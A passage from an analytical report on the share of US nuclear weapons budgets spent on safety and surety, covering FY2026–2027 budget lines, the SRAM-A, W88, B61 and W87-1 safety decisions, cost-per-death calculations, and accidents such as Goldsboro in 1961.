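These research lines are large partly because the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests. Schwartz (1998), summarising a four-year Brookings Institution study of US nuclear spending in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, reported that the Energy Department then proposed to spend at least $4.5 billion a year on maintaining the stockpile without nuclear tests. Comparable work had cost an average of $3.6 billion a year from 1948 to 1991, when the country was building hundreds or thousands of warheads a year and testing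 them often. The broadest count therefore includes much work once classed as weapons testing, so its size is a misleading measure of concern about accidents.

A critic could count only part of a budget line. Counting all of Surety Technology, half of the anti-tampering, transport and guarding lines, a quarter of Stockpile Operations, a tenth of each research line and none of the plant safety line gives a 2026 total of about $1.55 billion, or 7.6 percent of the account. Counting all of the guarding raises it to 10.7 percent. The weights are guesses, but they show that the total depends far more on how much of the guarding and upkeep is counted than on anything in the surety line.

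The broad count that extends only as far as guarding comes closest to the Energy Department's definition of surety, but the match is loose. The count includes plant safety, which is outside that definition, and omits use-control work that the budget lists under Stockpile Operations.

### Surety spending inside other lines

Much of that missing work is in Multi-Weapon Systems, a shared budget line that received $633.3 million in 2026. It pays for the new code system, use-control studies and nuclear explosive safety analysis, as well as reliability reports, tests of electronic parts and support for a radar at a test range.

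The public budget does not split the $633.3 million among these jobs, partly because the department uses this line for some work that classification rules keep out of the budgets for individual weapons. The narrow share for 2026 is therefore somewhere between 0.16 percent, if none of the money is for surety work, and 3.3 percent, if all of it is.

The department's plans for 2027 list 16 activities for Multi-Weapon Systems, six of which are plainly surety work. If those six took six-sixteenths of the $741.3 million request, they would cost $278 million, and the narrow share for 2027 would rise from 0.23 to 1.2 percent. This is only an illustration, since there is no reason to expect each activity to cost the same, but it suggests that actual surety spending could be several times the amount in the surety line.

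The table also leaves out the safety costs embedded in new and refurbished warheads. Congress enacted $2.97 billion for these warhead programmes in 2026, about 14.6 percent of the account. Every tenth of that money counted as safety would add about 1.5 percentage points to the 2026 share.

The cost of a building can also include safety spending. The department is replacing Building 9212, a uranium plant in Tennessee that does not meet modern standards for nuclear safety and security. Its replacement, the Uranium Processing Facility, is estimated to cost $10.35 billion in total. It received $730 million in 2026, more than twice the combined budget for surety technology, protection from tampering, and safety and environmental operations. But the country also needs the new plant to keep making uranium parts for warheads, so only some of the cost is for safety.

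Even the broadest count omits some spending that could be classed as safety. Including the $688 million for information technology and cybersecurity in 2026 would raise the share from 27.5 to 30.9 percent. Adding the budgets for operating and maintaining facilities would raise it to about 43 percent. The department says that work includes safe operation and the upkeep of "vital safety systems", but counting all of it as safety would include much of the ordinary cost of running a weapons industry.

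### Why the share falls when safety spending rises

Between 2026 and the 2027 request, funding for the first five lines grows by 12.6 percent but shrinks from 10.0 to 8.4 percent of the account. Funding for all eight lines grows by 17.8 percent but falls from 27.5 to 24.0 percent of the account, because the account grows by 35 percent. Nearly half of the account's increase is for modernising production, and the plutonium pit production programme alone accounts for about a third. A government can therefore lower its safety share by spending more on production, without cutting safety spending.

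Part of the fall also comes from how the government reports the money. The 2026 figure leaves out the $3.885 billion from the Working Families Tax Cut Act, none of which is earmarked for surety, guarding or transport. The money includes $1.5 billion for the ability to make the main stages of warheads, $1 billion for faster construction and $540 million for overdue maintenance and repairs.

Adding all the extra money to 2026 raises the account from $20.378 billion to $24.263 billion. The narrow share becomes 0.13 percent, and the share for the first five lines falls to 8.4 percent, the same as in the 2027 request. The broadest count also rises, because it includes $53 million of the extra money for an underground laboratory under Assessment Science and $115 million for artificial intelligence under the computing programme. That count is then $5.768 billion of $24.263 billion, or 23.8 percent,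 compared with 24.0 percent in the 2027 request, so nearly all of the apparent fall disappears.

Assigning the money to fiscal 2026 is better for comparing activity, because the agency expects to commit most of it that year. The money could also be assigned to 2025, the fiscal year in which the law passed. That would lower the 2025 share from 8.8 to 7.4 percent for the first five lines and from 25.2 to 21.7 percent for all eight. The adjusted 2026 shares are slightly too low, because some of the money will be committed later. For example, $127.7 million of the $400 million for a new sea-launched cruise missile warhead was left for 2027 at the latest. The law provides the money through fiscal 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

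### Has Congress approved the 2027 budget?

The 2027 shares in the tables are based on the budget request because, as of late November 2026, almost two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not enacted a 2027 budget for the warhead programme. The 2026 budget was also late. President Trump signed it into law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

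The House committee voted 34 to 25 to approve a bill that would give NNSA about $27 billion for all its work, including naval reactors and nonproliferation. That is $1.67 billion more than in 2026, according to *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds* in the trade publication Defense Daily. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $5.73 billion, or 17 percent, below the agency's request.

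The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills on 12 November. Its draft of the bill that funds NNSA would give the agency more than the House bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, said in October that he expected it to pass before 11 December.

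A cut to the total could raise the safety share. If Congress cut the whole $5.73 billion from the weapons account but left all eight lines in the table alone, the account would be $21.7 billion. The first five lines would make up 10.6 percent of it, and all eight would make up 30.4 percent. Congress would probably cut some of those lines too, so these figures are upper estimates for a cut of that size.

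The armed services committees had approved bills that would authorise $27.59 billion (House) and $27.02 billion (Senate) for the weapons account. Authorising a programme doesn't provide money for it, so these figures can't replace the missing 2027 total. The Senate bill would authorise less than the department requested for Assessment Science, one of the budget lines in the broadest count.

### Adding the military's side

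The discussion so far covers only warheads and the laboratories and plants that support them. The table compares the 2026 safety counts with the two versions of the warhead account and with the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year estimate of $946 billion for both departments.

| What counts as safety, 2026 | Enacted warhead account ($20.4 billion) | Account plus the separate law ($24.3 billion) | Both departments, yearly average ($94.6 billion) |
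|---|---|---|---|
| Surety Technology only | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| First five lines | 10.0% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| All eight lines | 27.5% | 23.8% | 5.9% |

The last column understates the overall safety share because its total includes the Defense Department's spending, but its safety figures leave out that department's guards and safety training. It also compares one year's safety budget with a ten-year average.

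The clearest military item is the $79 billion for modernising command, control, communications and early warning, which is 8.4 percent of the $946 billion. The share rises to 9.7 percent without the $129 billion that the budget office added for likely cost overruns. Neither percentage reflects the full cost of the network, because the office lists the operation of nuclear forces separately.

Adding $7.9 billion, one-tenth of that sum, to the first five lines gives about $9.9 billion a year, or 10.5 percent of the two departments' spending. Adding it to all eight lines gives 14.3 percent. These percentages are closer to those for the warhead account, but only if the whole modernisation programme counts as safety.

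Counting the full cost of the network that carries the president's orders as safety spending would overstate safety's share, because much of that cost comes from making the network survive a nuclear attack. A state that cared only about stopping unauthorised launches could spend far less by locking up its weapons and keeping the codes in a well-guarded safe. Its leaders would probably reject this arrangement because they would be unable to respond quickly.

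Still, the expensive network helps with restraint. If leaders trust that they can send an order after an attack, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning or to give junior commanders the authority to fire if contact is lost. Any split of the network's cost between "always" and "never" would have to be a rule of thumb, such as half each.

The historical figures have the same problem. Schwartz put US spending on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 through 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or about $5.8 trillion including the future costs of dismantling weapons and cleaning up nuclear waste. In his summary of the full study, published as the book *Atomic Audit*, he attributed 86 percent of the spending to delivery systems, defences against attack, and the targeting and control of the arsenal combined. This spending made it possible to fire the weapons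 on command and, he said, ensured that they "would not go off unless valid launch orders were issued".

The 86 percent includes the bombers, missiles and submarines themselves, as well as air and missile defences, so it is not a safety share. It also cannot be compared directly with today's 8.4 percent for modernising command and control, which covers a much smaller set of activities and excludes the cost of the weapons that the network controls.

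### No official total

Calculating safety's share of the budget requires a reliable total for nuclear weapons spending, and Schwartz found that the US government had never tried to keep one, either for each year or for the whole period. Many records were incomplete or missing. An official who maintained the Energy Department's historical budget database told the researchers that their figures were more reliable than his, because the department had no record of how it had calculated many of its own.

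The biggest uncertainty was how much of the cost of general-purpose forces to count as nuclear. In the 1950s, the Army, Navy and Air Force gave nuclear weapons to many units that also fought with conventional ones, and nobody kept separate accounts. Schwartz's team assigned 15 percent of the cost of these forces from 1946 to 1996 to nuclear weapons, or $1.2 trillion. Using 20 percent would have added $400 billion. Schwartz suspected that the real share in the 1950s and 1960s was much higher, perhaps close to 50 percent.

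An extra $400 billion would make the $5.5 trillion total about 7 percent larger. A safety programme that made up 10 percent of the original total would make up 9.3 percent of the new one, with no change in spending on it. This change is small compared with the effect of the dispute over what counts as safety, but it would be larger if Schwartz was right about the early Cold War.

Schwartz wanted Congress to require a yearly audit of nuclear spending across the whole government. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates now fill some of the gap, but they project the cost of current plans and do not show what the government actually spent.

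A later study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, tried again to sort the money by purpose. In *Nuclear Security Spending* (2009), Schwartz and Deepti Choubey used five categories:

- nuclear forces and their operational support
- environmental and health costs left over from earlier weapons work
- missile defence
- nuclear threat reduction, which includes efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials
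- preparation for nuclear incidents.

These categories help separate the cost of having an arsenal from the cost of cleaning up after it or defending against other countries' weapons, but they do not isolate spending on the safety of US weapons. Surety research, coded locks and the guarding of warheads all fall under nuclear forces and operational support, alongside the missiles and submarines. Much of the threat reduction category is for securing material in other countries and preventing proliferation, so it would be a poor substitute for the lines in the warhead budget as a measure of safety spending.

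Other nuclear-armed states publish little that can be compared with these figures. Britain and France publish overall spending on their nuclear forces, but neither is known to publish a regular budget line equivalent to Surety Technology, or a total that separates warhead safety and use control from the rest of the programme. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea disclose much less. Any of these states could still be funding safety within warhead, military or security budgets, as the United States does with much of its own safety spending. The available percentages therefore describe only US accounts and can't be taken as an international norm.

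## When did weapons programmes pay for more safety, and when did they refuse?

How much of a weapons budget goes to safety depends on decisions about particular weapons. Officials must decide whether a safer design is worth the money, missile range or time they would have to give up for it. They faced this choice over older bombs in the 1970s, the Trident submarine missile in the 1980s and 1990s, and two recent warhead programmes, the B61-12 and the W87-1.

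### Fixing the bombs already in service

By 1972, engineers at Sandia had devised electrical protection based on strong and weak links. It entered service in new bombs in 1977. Older weapons still lacked it, so officials could pay to add it, withdraw those weapons, or wait for newer ones to replace them.

Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted the government to fix the old bombs or withdraw them. He argued that nobody could presume the bombs were safe any more, given what engineers had learned about short circuits in fires, though he did not claim they were unsafe.

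Other managers at Sandia opposed a retrofit. They worried that it would make the laboratory look as if it had been wrong about safety for years. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that research money should not go to bombs already in the stockpile.

Glenn Fowler, the vice president above Peurifoy, supported him. In 1974 he wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, the official in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* records the letter's subject line as "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". The letter angered officials in Washington because they could no longer say they had not been warned.

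Waiting for replacements made sense if the wait was short. A retrofit costs about the same whether a weapon has five or 16 years of service left, but over 16 years it gives more than three times as much protection for the money. People raised concerns from 1974 onwards about the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, but the missile was still on alert aircraft about 16 years later, in 1990. Its planned replacement, with modern safety features throughout, was not due until 1993.

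*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, called the electrical protection "relatively simple and inexpensive". Its price was less of an obstacle than the limited budget for improving old weapons and the priority officials gave to producing new ones.

The Sandia engineers kept up the pressure. They briefed more than 5,000 people, according to a tribute to Peurifoy from Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), and brought burned circuit boards to show what a fire could do. Peurifoy and a colleague also refused to sign releases for new weapons that lacked the protection. The refusals worked, but they gave the engineers no leverage over weapons the military already had.

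A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the government had known about technical fixes since 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988, a review led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, found that "attention to safety has waned", but officials still did little about the SRAM-A.

People outside the programme finally got the SRAM-A moved. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, where Peurifoy had half an hour to brief him, and Glenn took the matter to the Energy Secretary. The Washington Post ran a series of articles on weapon safety in the spring of 1990, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of the US stockpile had the modern electrical protection, 22 years after Carl Walske set the one-in-a-million limit.

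Those who had resisted could point out that no US weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and that none had scattered plutonium since 1968, when the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Drell's panel praised the two departments for this record, but warned against letting success and luck "breed complacency".

The campaigners had the stronger argument. There had been too few accidents for the clean record to show that the old circuits met the limit, and the fix was cheap. Taking the missile off alert was even cheaper, but the panel pointed out that crews would load the stored missiles in a crisis, when people would be under great stress and an accident would be more dangerous than usual.

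### Safer explosive or an eighth warhead

The panel found it harder to decide about the W88, a warhead for the Trident II missiles on US submarines. Officials had chosen conventional high explosive for it in 1983. The panel reported that conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, compared with 1,200 or more for insensitive explosive.

The missile's layout adds to the danger. To fit three rocket stages into a submarine's launch tube, designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. An accident during loading might set off the motor, and fragments might then set off the explosive in the warheads, which could scatter plutonium near a port. The panel also worried that several impacts at once might cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit.

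The officials who made the 1983 choice wanted the missile to reach its full range with all eight warheads. They also judged that insensitive explosive would add almost nothing to safety, because the submarines and their bases were isolated. Using it would have meant accepting one of three losses:

- a modestly lower yield for each warhead
- perhaps 10 percent less range
- seven warheads instead of eight.

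The panel did not recommend a new design. It first wanted a policy review, with better data on the risk and estimates of cost and delay. The timing was good because the shutdown of Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium pits, had interrupted production of the W88. That May, Cheney told reporters that the warhead met current standards and was safe when properly deployed (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

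Harvey and Michalowski (1994) estimated in *Nuclear weapons safety* that making Trident safer would cost several billion dollars, require a small number of nuclear tests, and have only minor effects on operations. According to the Stanford University News Service, the options in an earlier report by the two researchers would cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion and cause delays of two to five years.

Much of the lost performance could be recovered by carrying fewer warheads. The table combines the panel's estimates with theirs.

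| Change to the Trident II | Loss | How to recover the range |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, at full yield | About 10% of range | Carry one fewer warhead |
| Third-stage propellant that is very hard to detonate | Less than 4% of range, or 8–13% of the submarine's patrol area | Carry one fewer warhead |
| No third stage | A larger loss of range | Carry three fewer warheads |

The main reason for the 1983 choice was disappearing. The START II arms control treaty was expected to cut the load from eight warheads to four, and Harvey argued that the safety changes would then add no net weight and would not reduce the range.

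Harvey and Michalowski estimated that an accident releasing 10 kilograms of plutonium at a Trident base would cause between 20 and 3,000 extra cancer deaths over 30 years. Natural radiation would cause about 750 in the same area over the same period. They worried less about these deaths than about the public's reaction, which they thought could end the Trident programme. They considered Trident missiles the only US weapons on daily alert that could survive a surprise attack.

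Defense officials opposed changing missiles to make them safer. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's top official for nuclear weapons, told the Senate in 1992 there was not enough evidence to justify changing any missile's warheads or propellants. In May 1993, John Deutch of the Defense Department testified that putting insensitive explosive in the W88 would not be worth the cost of more than $3 billion. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, went further, saying there would be "no gain in safety".

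These statements appear in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a brief for the advocacy group Tri-Valley CAREs that argued against redesigning warheads. The brief quotes the testimony selectively, but Deutch and Mitchell had no obvious reason to share the group's aims.

Mitchell's claim is hard to reconcile with the impact speeds the panel reported, unless a serious impact had become almost impossible. The Navy had made such an impact much less likely by having crews load the missile into the submarine before adding the warheads, so a missile dropped during loading would have no warheads on it. The change required no new warhead, and the panel had noted that it would remove the worry about loading accidents.

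### What would it cost to prevent one death?

The cost-benefit argument against a refit starts from Fetter and von Hippel's calculation in *The Hazard from Plutonium Dispersal by Nuclear-warhead Accidents* (1990). According to Mello, they imagined the explosive in ten W88 warheads going off at the Trident base upwind of Seattle, which might eventually cause about 1,000 cancer deaths. They assumed, for the sake of argument, a 0.1 percent chance of this each year, which gives an expected toll of one death a year.

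They put the cost of insensitive explosive for about 3,000 submarine warheads at $1 billion, and the cost per death avoided at around $100 million. The formula is

cost per death avoided = programme cost ÷ (yearly chance of an accident × deaths per accident × years of service).

A result of $100 million implies about ten years of service. The W88 has served for roughly 35 years, so the calculation undercounted the benefit. The next table shows how much the result changes with this and other assumptions, without adjusting for inflation or giving less weight to later deaths.

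| Assumptions | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, ten years | $100 million |
| $1 billion, 35 years | $29 million |
| $3 billion (Deutch's figure), 35 years | $86 million |
| $3 billion, 35 years, and safer loading cuts the risk tenfold | $857 million |

Fetter and von Hippel compared their result with medical and road safety programmes that cost between $20,000 and $400,000 per life saved. The lowest cost per life saved in the table is about 70 times the top of that range. If an accident caused 3,000 deaths instead of 1,000, it would still be more than 20 times as high, so the refit was a poor use of money if only cancer deaths are counted.

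The House Armed Services Committee panel estimated that cleanup would add half a billion dollars or more to the cost of a detonation that contaminated 100 square kilometres. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of an accident adds up to about 3.5 percent over 35 years, so a $1 billion refit would have to prevent an accident costing about $29 billion to pay for itself. Cleanup alone would probably not cost that much, but losing the whole submarine missile force could, which is why the case for a refit depends so heavily on Harvey and Michalowski's political argument.

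The calculation also leaves out the chance of a nuclear explosion. If one such accident in 100 led to an explosion that killed 100,000 people, that would add 1,000 expected deaths per accident, and the refit would look twice as good. At one in ten, it would look 11 times as good. Drell's panel wrote that, for some warheads, new three-dimensional computer models had shown a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than experts had believed, and that some weapons still lacked the data for a credible safety analysis. Someone who distrusted the official estimates could therefore accept every other number in the calculation and still want the refit.

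The need for nuclear testing was another obstacle. Mello cites an estimate by Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that adding insensitive explosive to a warhead would take about six nuclear tests. By 1993 the United States had stopped testing and was hoping for a worldwide ban, and more tests could have encouraged other countries to continue theirs.

This changed the minds of safety advocates. Drell and Peurifoy wrote that the government should not alter the nuclear parts of warheads if it could no longer test them, and that stronger controls on the spread of nuclear weapons would do more for safety. If Trident still needed improvement, they preferred to change the missile. The Navy could put blast shielding around the third-stage motor, change its propellant, or remove the motor and carry four warheads.

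Peurifoy opposed this safety upgrade even though he had spent years demanding others. He did not think all spending in the name of safety was worthwhile. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, he later complained that the weapon programme's managers seemed to see their mission as increasing its budget and protecting its payroll.

Mello suspected the same motive in the laboratories' calls for safer warheads after the Cold War. He also argued that making thousands of new warheads would expose workers to accidents and radioactive waste, possibly causing more harm than the new design prevented. That is a fair point, though he gives no estimate of the harm to compare with the benefit.

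The W88 kept its conventional explosive. *Take your pick*, in Physics Today, reports that US submarine warheads still use conventional explosive and that experts expect the planned W93 to use insensitive explosive. The first W93 is due in 2035, so the consequences of the 1983 choice will have lasted more than half a century.

### The B61 and the fire-resistant pit

Drell's panel also wanted every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft to have both insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit. The B61 bombs already had the explosive, but adding the pit would have meant rebuilding the first stage of each bomb.

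Richard Claytor, the Energy Department official responsible for the weapons programme, told Congress in 1991 that this would be "a very costly upgrade to accomplish a modest improvement in safety". He thought the benefit could be especially small for weapons that the military normally kept in bunkers. The Air Force concluded that adding the pit to bombs and cruise missiles that already had modern electrical protection and insensitive explosive would create more risk than it removed.

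Mello supports this refusal with a rough calculation. Drell's panel estimated that an explosion would contaminate about 100 times as much land as a fire. Insensitive explosive turns most would-be explosions into fires, so it removes about 99 percent of the danger. A fire-resistant pit can remove only part of the remaining 1 percent.

The estimate holds for accidents that would otherwise have set off the explosive. It is less relevant to accidents that would have been fires anyway, because safer explosive does little to reduce contamination from fires. For example, if there were 50 fires for every explosion, and the fires contaminated 50 square kilometres in total and the explosion 100, insensitive explosive would cut the total from 150 to 51, or by 66 percent. A fire-resistant pit could prevent much of the remaining contamination, so its value depends on how often aircraft carrying nuclear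 weapons catch fire.

That September, President George H. W. Bush took US bombers off alert and had their weapons put into storage. This left far fewer weapons near aircraft fuel, so a new pit would have less to protect against. The change was quick and required no new factory or nuclear test. But, as with the withdrawal of the SRAM-A from alert, a president could reverse the order in a crisis, when there would be too little time to add a new pit.

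The next opportunity to redesign the B61 came when its parts began to wear out. In September 2008, the two departments began studying how to extend its life. According to BASIC (2011), a security research group, they wanted to combine four versions of the bomb into one and were considering untried design options. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether they had allowed enough time for a study of that scope. BASIC lists four difficulties that GAO had identified: making critical materials and parts, meeting production requirements, the quality of finished weapons, and coordination between the NNSA and the Air Force.

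Adding untried surety features could have delayed the refurbishment of the B61. The United States had promised to keep B61s available to defend its NATO allies, and the old bombs would not last indefinitely. An official could favour a safer design in principle and still reject it because a delay would leave a gap in the bombs' availability. An advocate of the safer design could reply that the next chance to open up every bomb might be decades away.

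The result was the B61-12. GAO's *B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* (2018) describes the programme's purpose as maintaining the bombs' safety, security and effectiveness. The bomb received new safety and security equipment, and the Air Force developed a tail kit to make it more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. The total cost is $8.4 billion, up from a planned $8 billion.

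That total does not show how much the new safety equipment cost, or which features officials turned down and at what price. The B61-12 is therefore weaker evidence of a refusal than the W88 or the rejected pits, but it does show how small the visible surety budget is compared with the cost of a warhead. GAO attributed the $400 million overrun to a problem with a purchased part. At its 2026 level, the Surety Technology budget line would take more than 12 years to add up to that amount.

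### How much does the safer explosive in a new warhead cost?

In 2018, by contrast, the NNSA dropped a plan for a warhead that submarines and land-based missiles could share. It chose instead to replace the W78 on land-based missiles with the W87-1, a new variant of the existing W87. According to Mello, the W78 has conventional explosive and the W87 has the insensitive kind, so this choice also meant a safer explosive.

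Officials had long favoured that choice. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons in 1978. In 1983 the two departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless the design or its military role required the smaller and lighter conventional kind. The W88 fell under that exception. For the W87-1, the department had the W87 design to build on and a new missile to carry the warhead.

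A warhead in an underground silo arguably has less need of the safer explosive, because it spends most of its life far from crashing aircraft and burning fuel. But the government was going to build a new warhead anyway, and leaving out the safer explosive might lock in the older kind for decades, as it did with the W88. This is a good argument for including it when the extra cost is small, but nobody can work out that cost from the total.

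The NNSA projects that the W87-1 warhead will cost $16 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. To find how much of that is for its safer explosive, an analyst has to subtract the cost of a warhead without it. No one has built that warhead, and analysts could reasonably make different assumptions about what it would be. The table uses invented costs for two possible versions.

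| Warhead used for comparison | Assumed cost | Extra cost of the W87-1 | What the extra money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refurbished W78 with conventional explosive | $10 billion | $6 billion (38% of $16 billion) | Safer explosive, new plutonium parts and many other changes |
| A new warhead with conventional explosive | $15.5 billion | $0.5 billion (3%) | Mainly the explosive, the means of starting it, and proof that it works |

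Spread over ten years, the embedded safety cost would be $600 million a year by the first comparison and $50 million by the second. Even $50 million a year is more than the Surety Technology budget line for 2026.

The first comparison overstates the cost of safety, because much of the $6 billion would replace ageing parts or meet other needs. The second could also mislead, because a version of the W87 with conventional explosive would be a new design. The W87's designers proved that it worked with insensitive explosive, and engineers would have to show without nuclear tests that the new design worked too. That design might cost more than the W87-1, in which case the safer explosive would save money.

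The W87-1's new pits add to the difficulty, because the plutonium programme that makes them will also supply other warheads. An accountant could charge the W87-1 for a share of the factories or only for the pits it receives, but neither method would show how much of the pits' cost comes from the choice of explosive.

A study comparing the costs and benefits of several designs before officials chose one would have helped. GAO later examined how far the NNSA had considered cost in its earlier decisions on the W87-1, and recommended that the agency require such programmes to follow best practices for comparing alternatives. Officials would then have a cost estimate for a design without the feature while that design was still a real option.

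### Did anyone work to a percentage?

Nothing in these cases suggests that officials set aside a fixed share of the budget for safety. If they had, cheap improvements should have gone ahead first while expensive ones waited for room in the budget. But electrical protection that the panel called inexpensive took more than 15 years to reach about half of the stockpile, while a $16 billion warhead with safer explosive went ahead.

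The people who argued over these weapons did not appeal to a percentage either. Deutch weighed the cost of a refit against its benefit, Claytor did the same for the fire-resistant pit, and Mitchell denied that there was a benefit. Drell's panel wrote that there was "no clear answer" to how safe is safe enough. It advised officials to use judgement, and to stop when even spending a lot of money and giving up significant performance would bring only marginal gains.

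The panel asked the weapons programme to devote more of its resources to safety, though not necessarily to grow. That amounts to asking for a higher share, but the panel stated its goals as features that weapons should have and gave no target percentage.

The programme for upgrading old weapons had a limited budget, which is one reason the retrofits were slow. That limit was a dollar ceiling on one programme, not a rule about safety's share of the total budget. Some officials may have privately used such a rule of thumb, and part of the panel's report is classified, but the public arguments can be explained without one.

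The outcome also depended on who made the decision. In 1990, two of the three members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinated the work of the Defense and Energy Departments, came from Defense. The service that used a weapon supplied the chair of the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service. The panel saw this as a conflict of interest. It wanted the Energy Department to chair the council on safety matters, and it wanted weapon developers to have to prove that a design was safe, instead of critics having to prove that it was not.

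Timing mattered at least as much, because changing an existing weapon for safety alone was much harder to justify than adding a safety feature to a new one, particularly when there was a cheaper option of changing how crews handled the weapon. Spending on safer designs therefore tends to rise and fall with warhead production, so safety's share of the budget in any one year depends partly on how many weapons the country is rebuilding.

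## Did the spending prevent accidents and unauthorised use?

No US nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, although the government acknowledges 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. In at least one of them, a single switch was probably all that prevented one. But serious accidents became rare after 1968, years before modern electrical protection entered service, so changes in how the military kept and moved its weapons deserve much of the credit.

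### The official list and its critics

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes the 32 accidents, which the military calls Broken Arrows. According to Reese, in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, an unexpected event counts as an accident if it leads to any of the following:

- a nuclear detonation
- a fire or ordinary explosion in a weapon or a radioactive part
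- the theft or loss of a weapon, including dropping it from an aircraft in an emergency
- an accidental or unauthorised launch that could risk starting a war
- an actual or implied danger to the public.

Twenty-seven of the accidents involved aircraft. Only two, at Palomares in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, spread radioactive material widely. Near Thule, a bomber crashed on the sea ice and fire destroyed its four weapons. Crews spent four months removing about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

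The department's list of accidents grew from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). The latest list still leaves out four accidents in 1962 during launches of Thor missiles from Johnston Island in the Pacific.

Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents, calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary". In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), he says that 16 of the accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core in it. The official list also omits some events that were more dangerous. One was at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961, when a fighter jet accidentally dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines, and burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters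 put out the fire before the bomb's high explosive went off. The list does include a very similar accident at a Pacific base in 1959, although the bomb's nuclear core was not near the aircraft.

Schlosser also obtained a military document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967, some trivial and some serious. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 US weapons had been in incidents between 1950 and 1968. These totals can't simply replace the 32, because the second counts weapons rather than events and both include much milder mishaps. But they show that the official list is a poor guide to how often something went wrong. The critics do not claim that any of these events caused a nuclear explosion, which would have been very hard to hide.

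### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia review from 1987 that explains how close the first bomb came to exploding:

1. As the aircraft twisted apart, the strain pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally remove from the cockpit with a cord.
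2. With the pin gone, a generator gave the bomb its own power as it fell free.
3. Pressure switches sensed the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. The bomb did not explode because one last switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still at "safe".

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned this bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's electrical contacts. Official accounts disagree about whether the bomb's high explosive detonated. The 1987 review reported that it did, but according to the Defense Department's list, there was no explosion.

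The first bomb arguably behaved as its designers intended, since the switch was there to stop it from exploding without a decision by the crew. But Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and he judged the bomb not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

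Jones had good reason to worry. In a film made for Sandia's staff, engineers mention about 30 other incidents in which this type of switch had operated by accident. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many switches were in use and for how long, but the incidents suggest that the outcome at Goldsboro depended partly on luck.

Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited the crash in a discussion of accidental war. According to notes that Wellerstein quotes, McNamara said the United States was spending millions of dollars to reduce the risk of an accidental missile launch but could not be completely sure of preventing one.

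### A warhead falls down a silo

On 5 December 1964, two airmen went to repair the security system at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota. While they were checking it, a small rocket near the top of the missile fired. The reentry vehicle, the casing that holds the warhead, fell about 75 feet (23 metres) to the bottom of the silo.

The fall tore away the section containing the batteries, leaving the warhead without power. Its safety devices also blocked arming because they had not sensed the sequence of events that should precede it. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's staff called such launch sensors "goofproofers" when explaining them to the military, and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

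Recovering the warhead was dangerous too. Sandia's report on the accident said technicians could have caused a serious mishap if they had not taken special care to keep static and other electricity away from the warhead.

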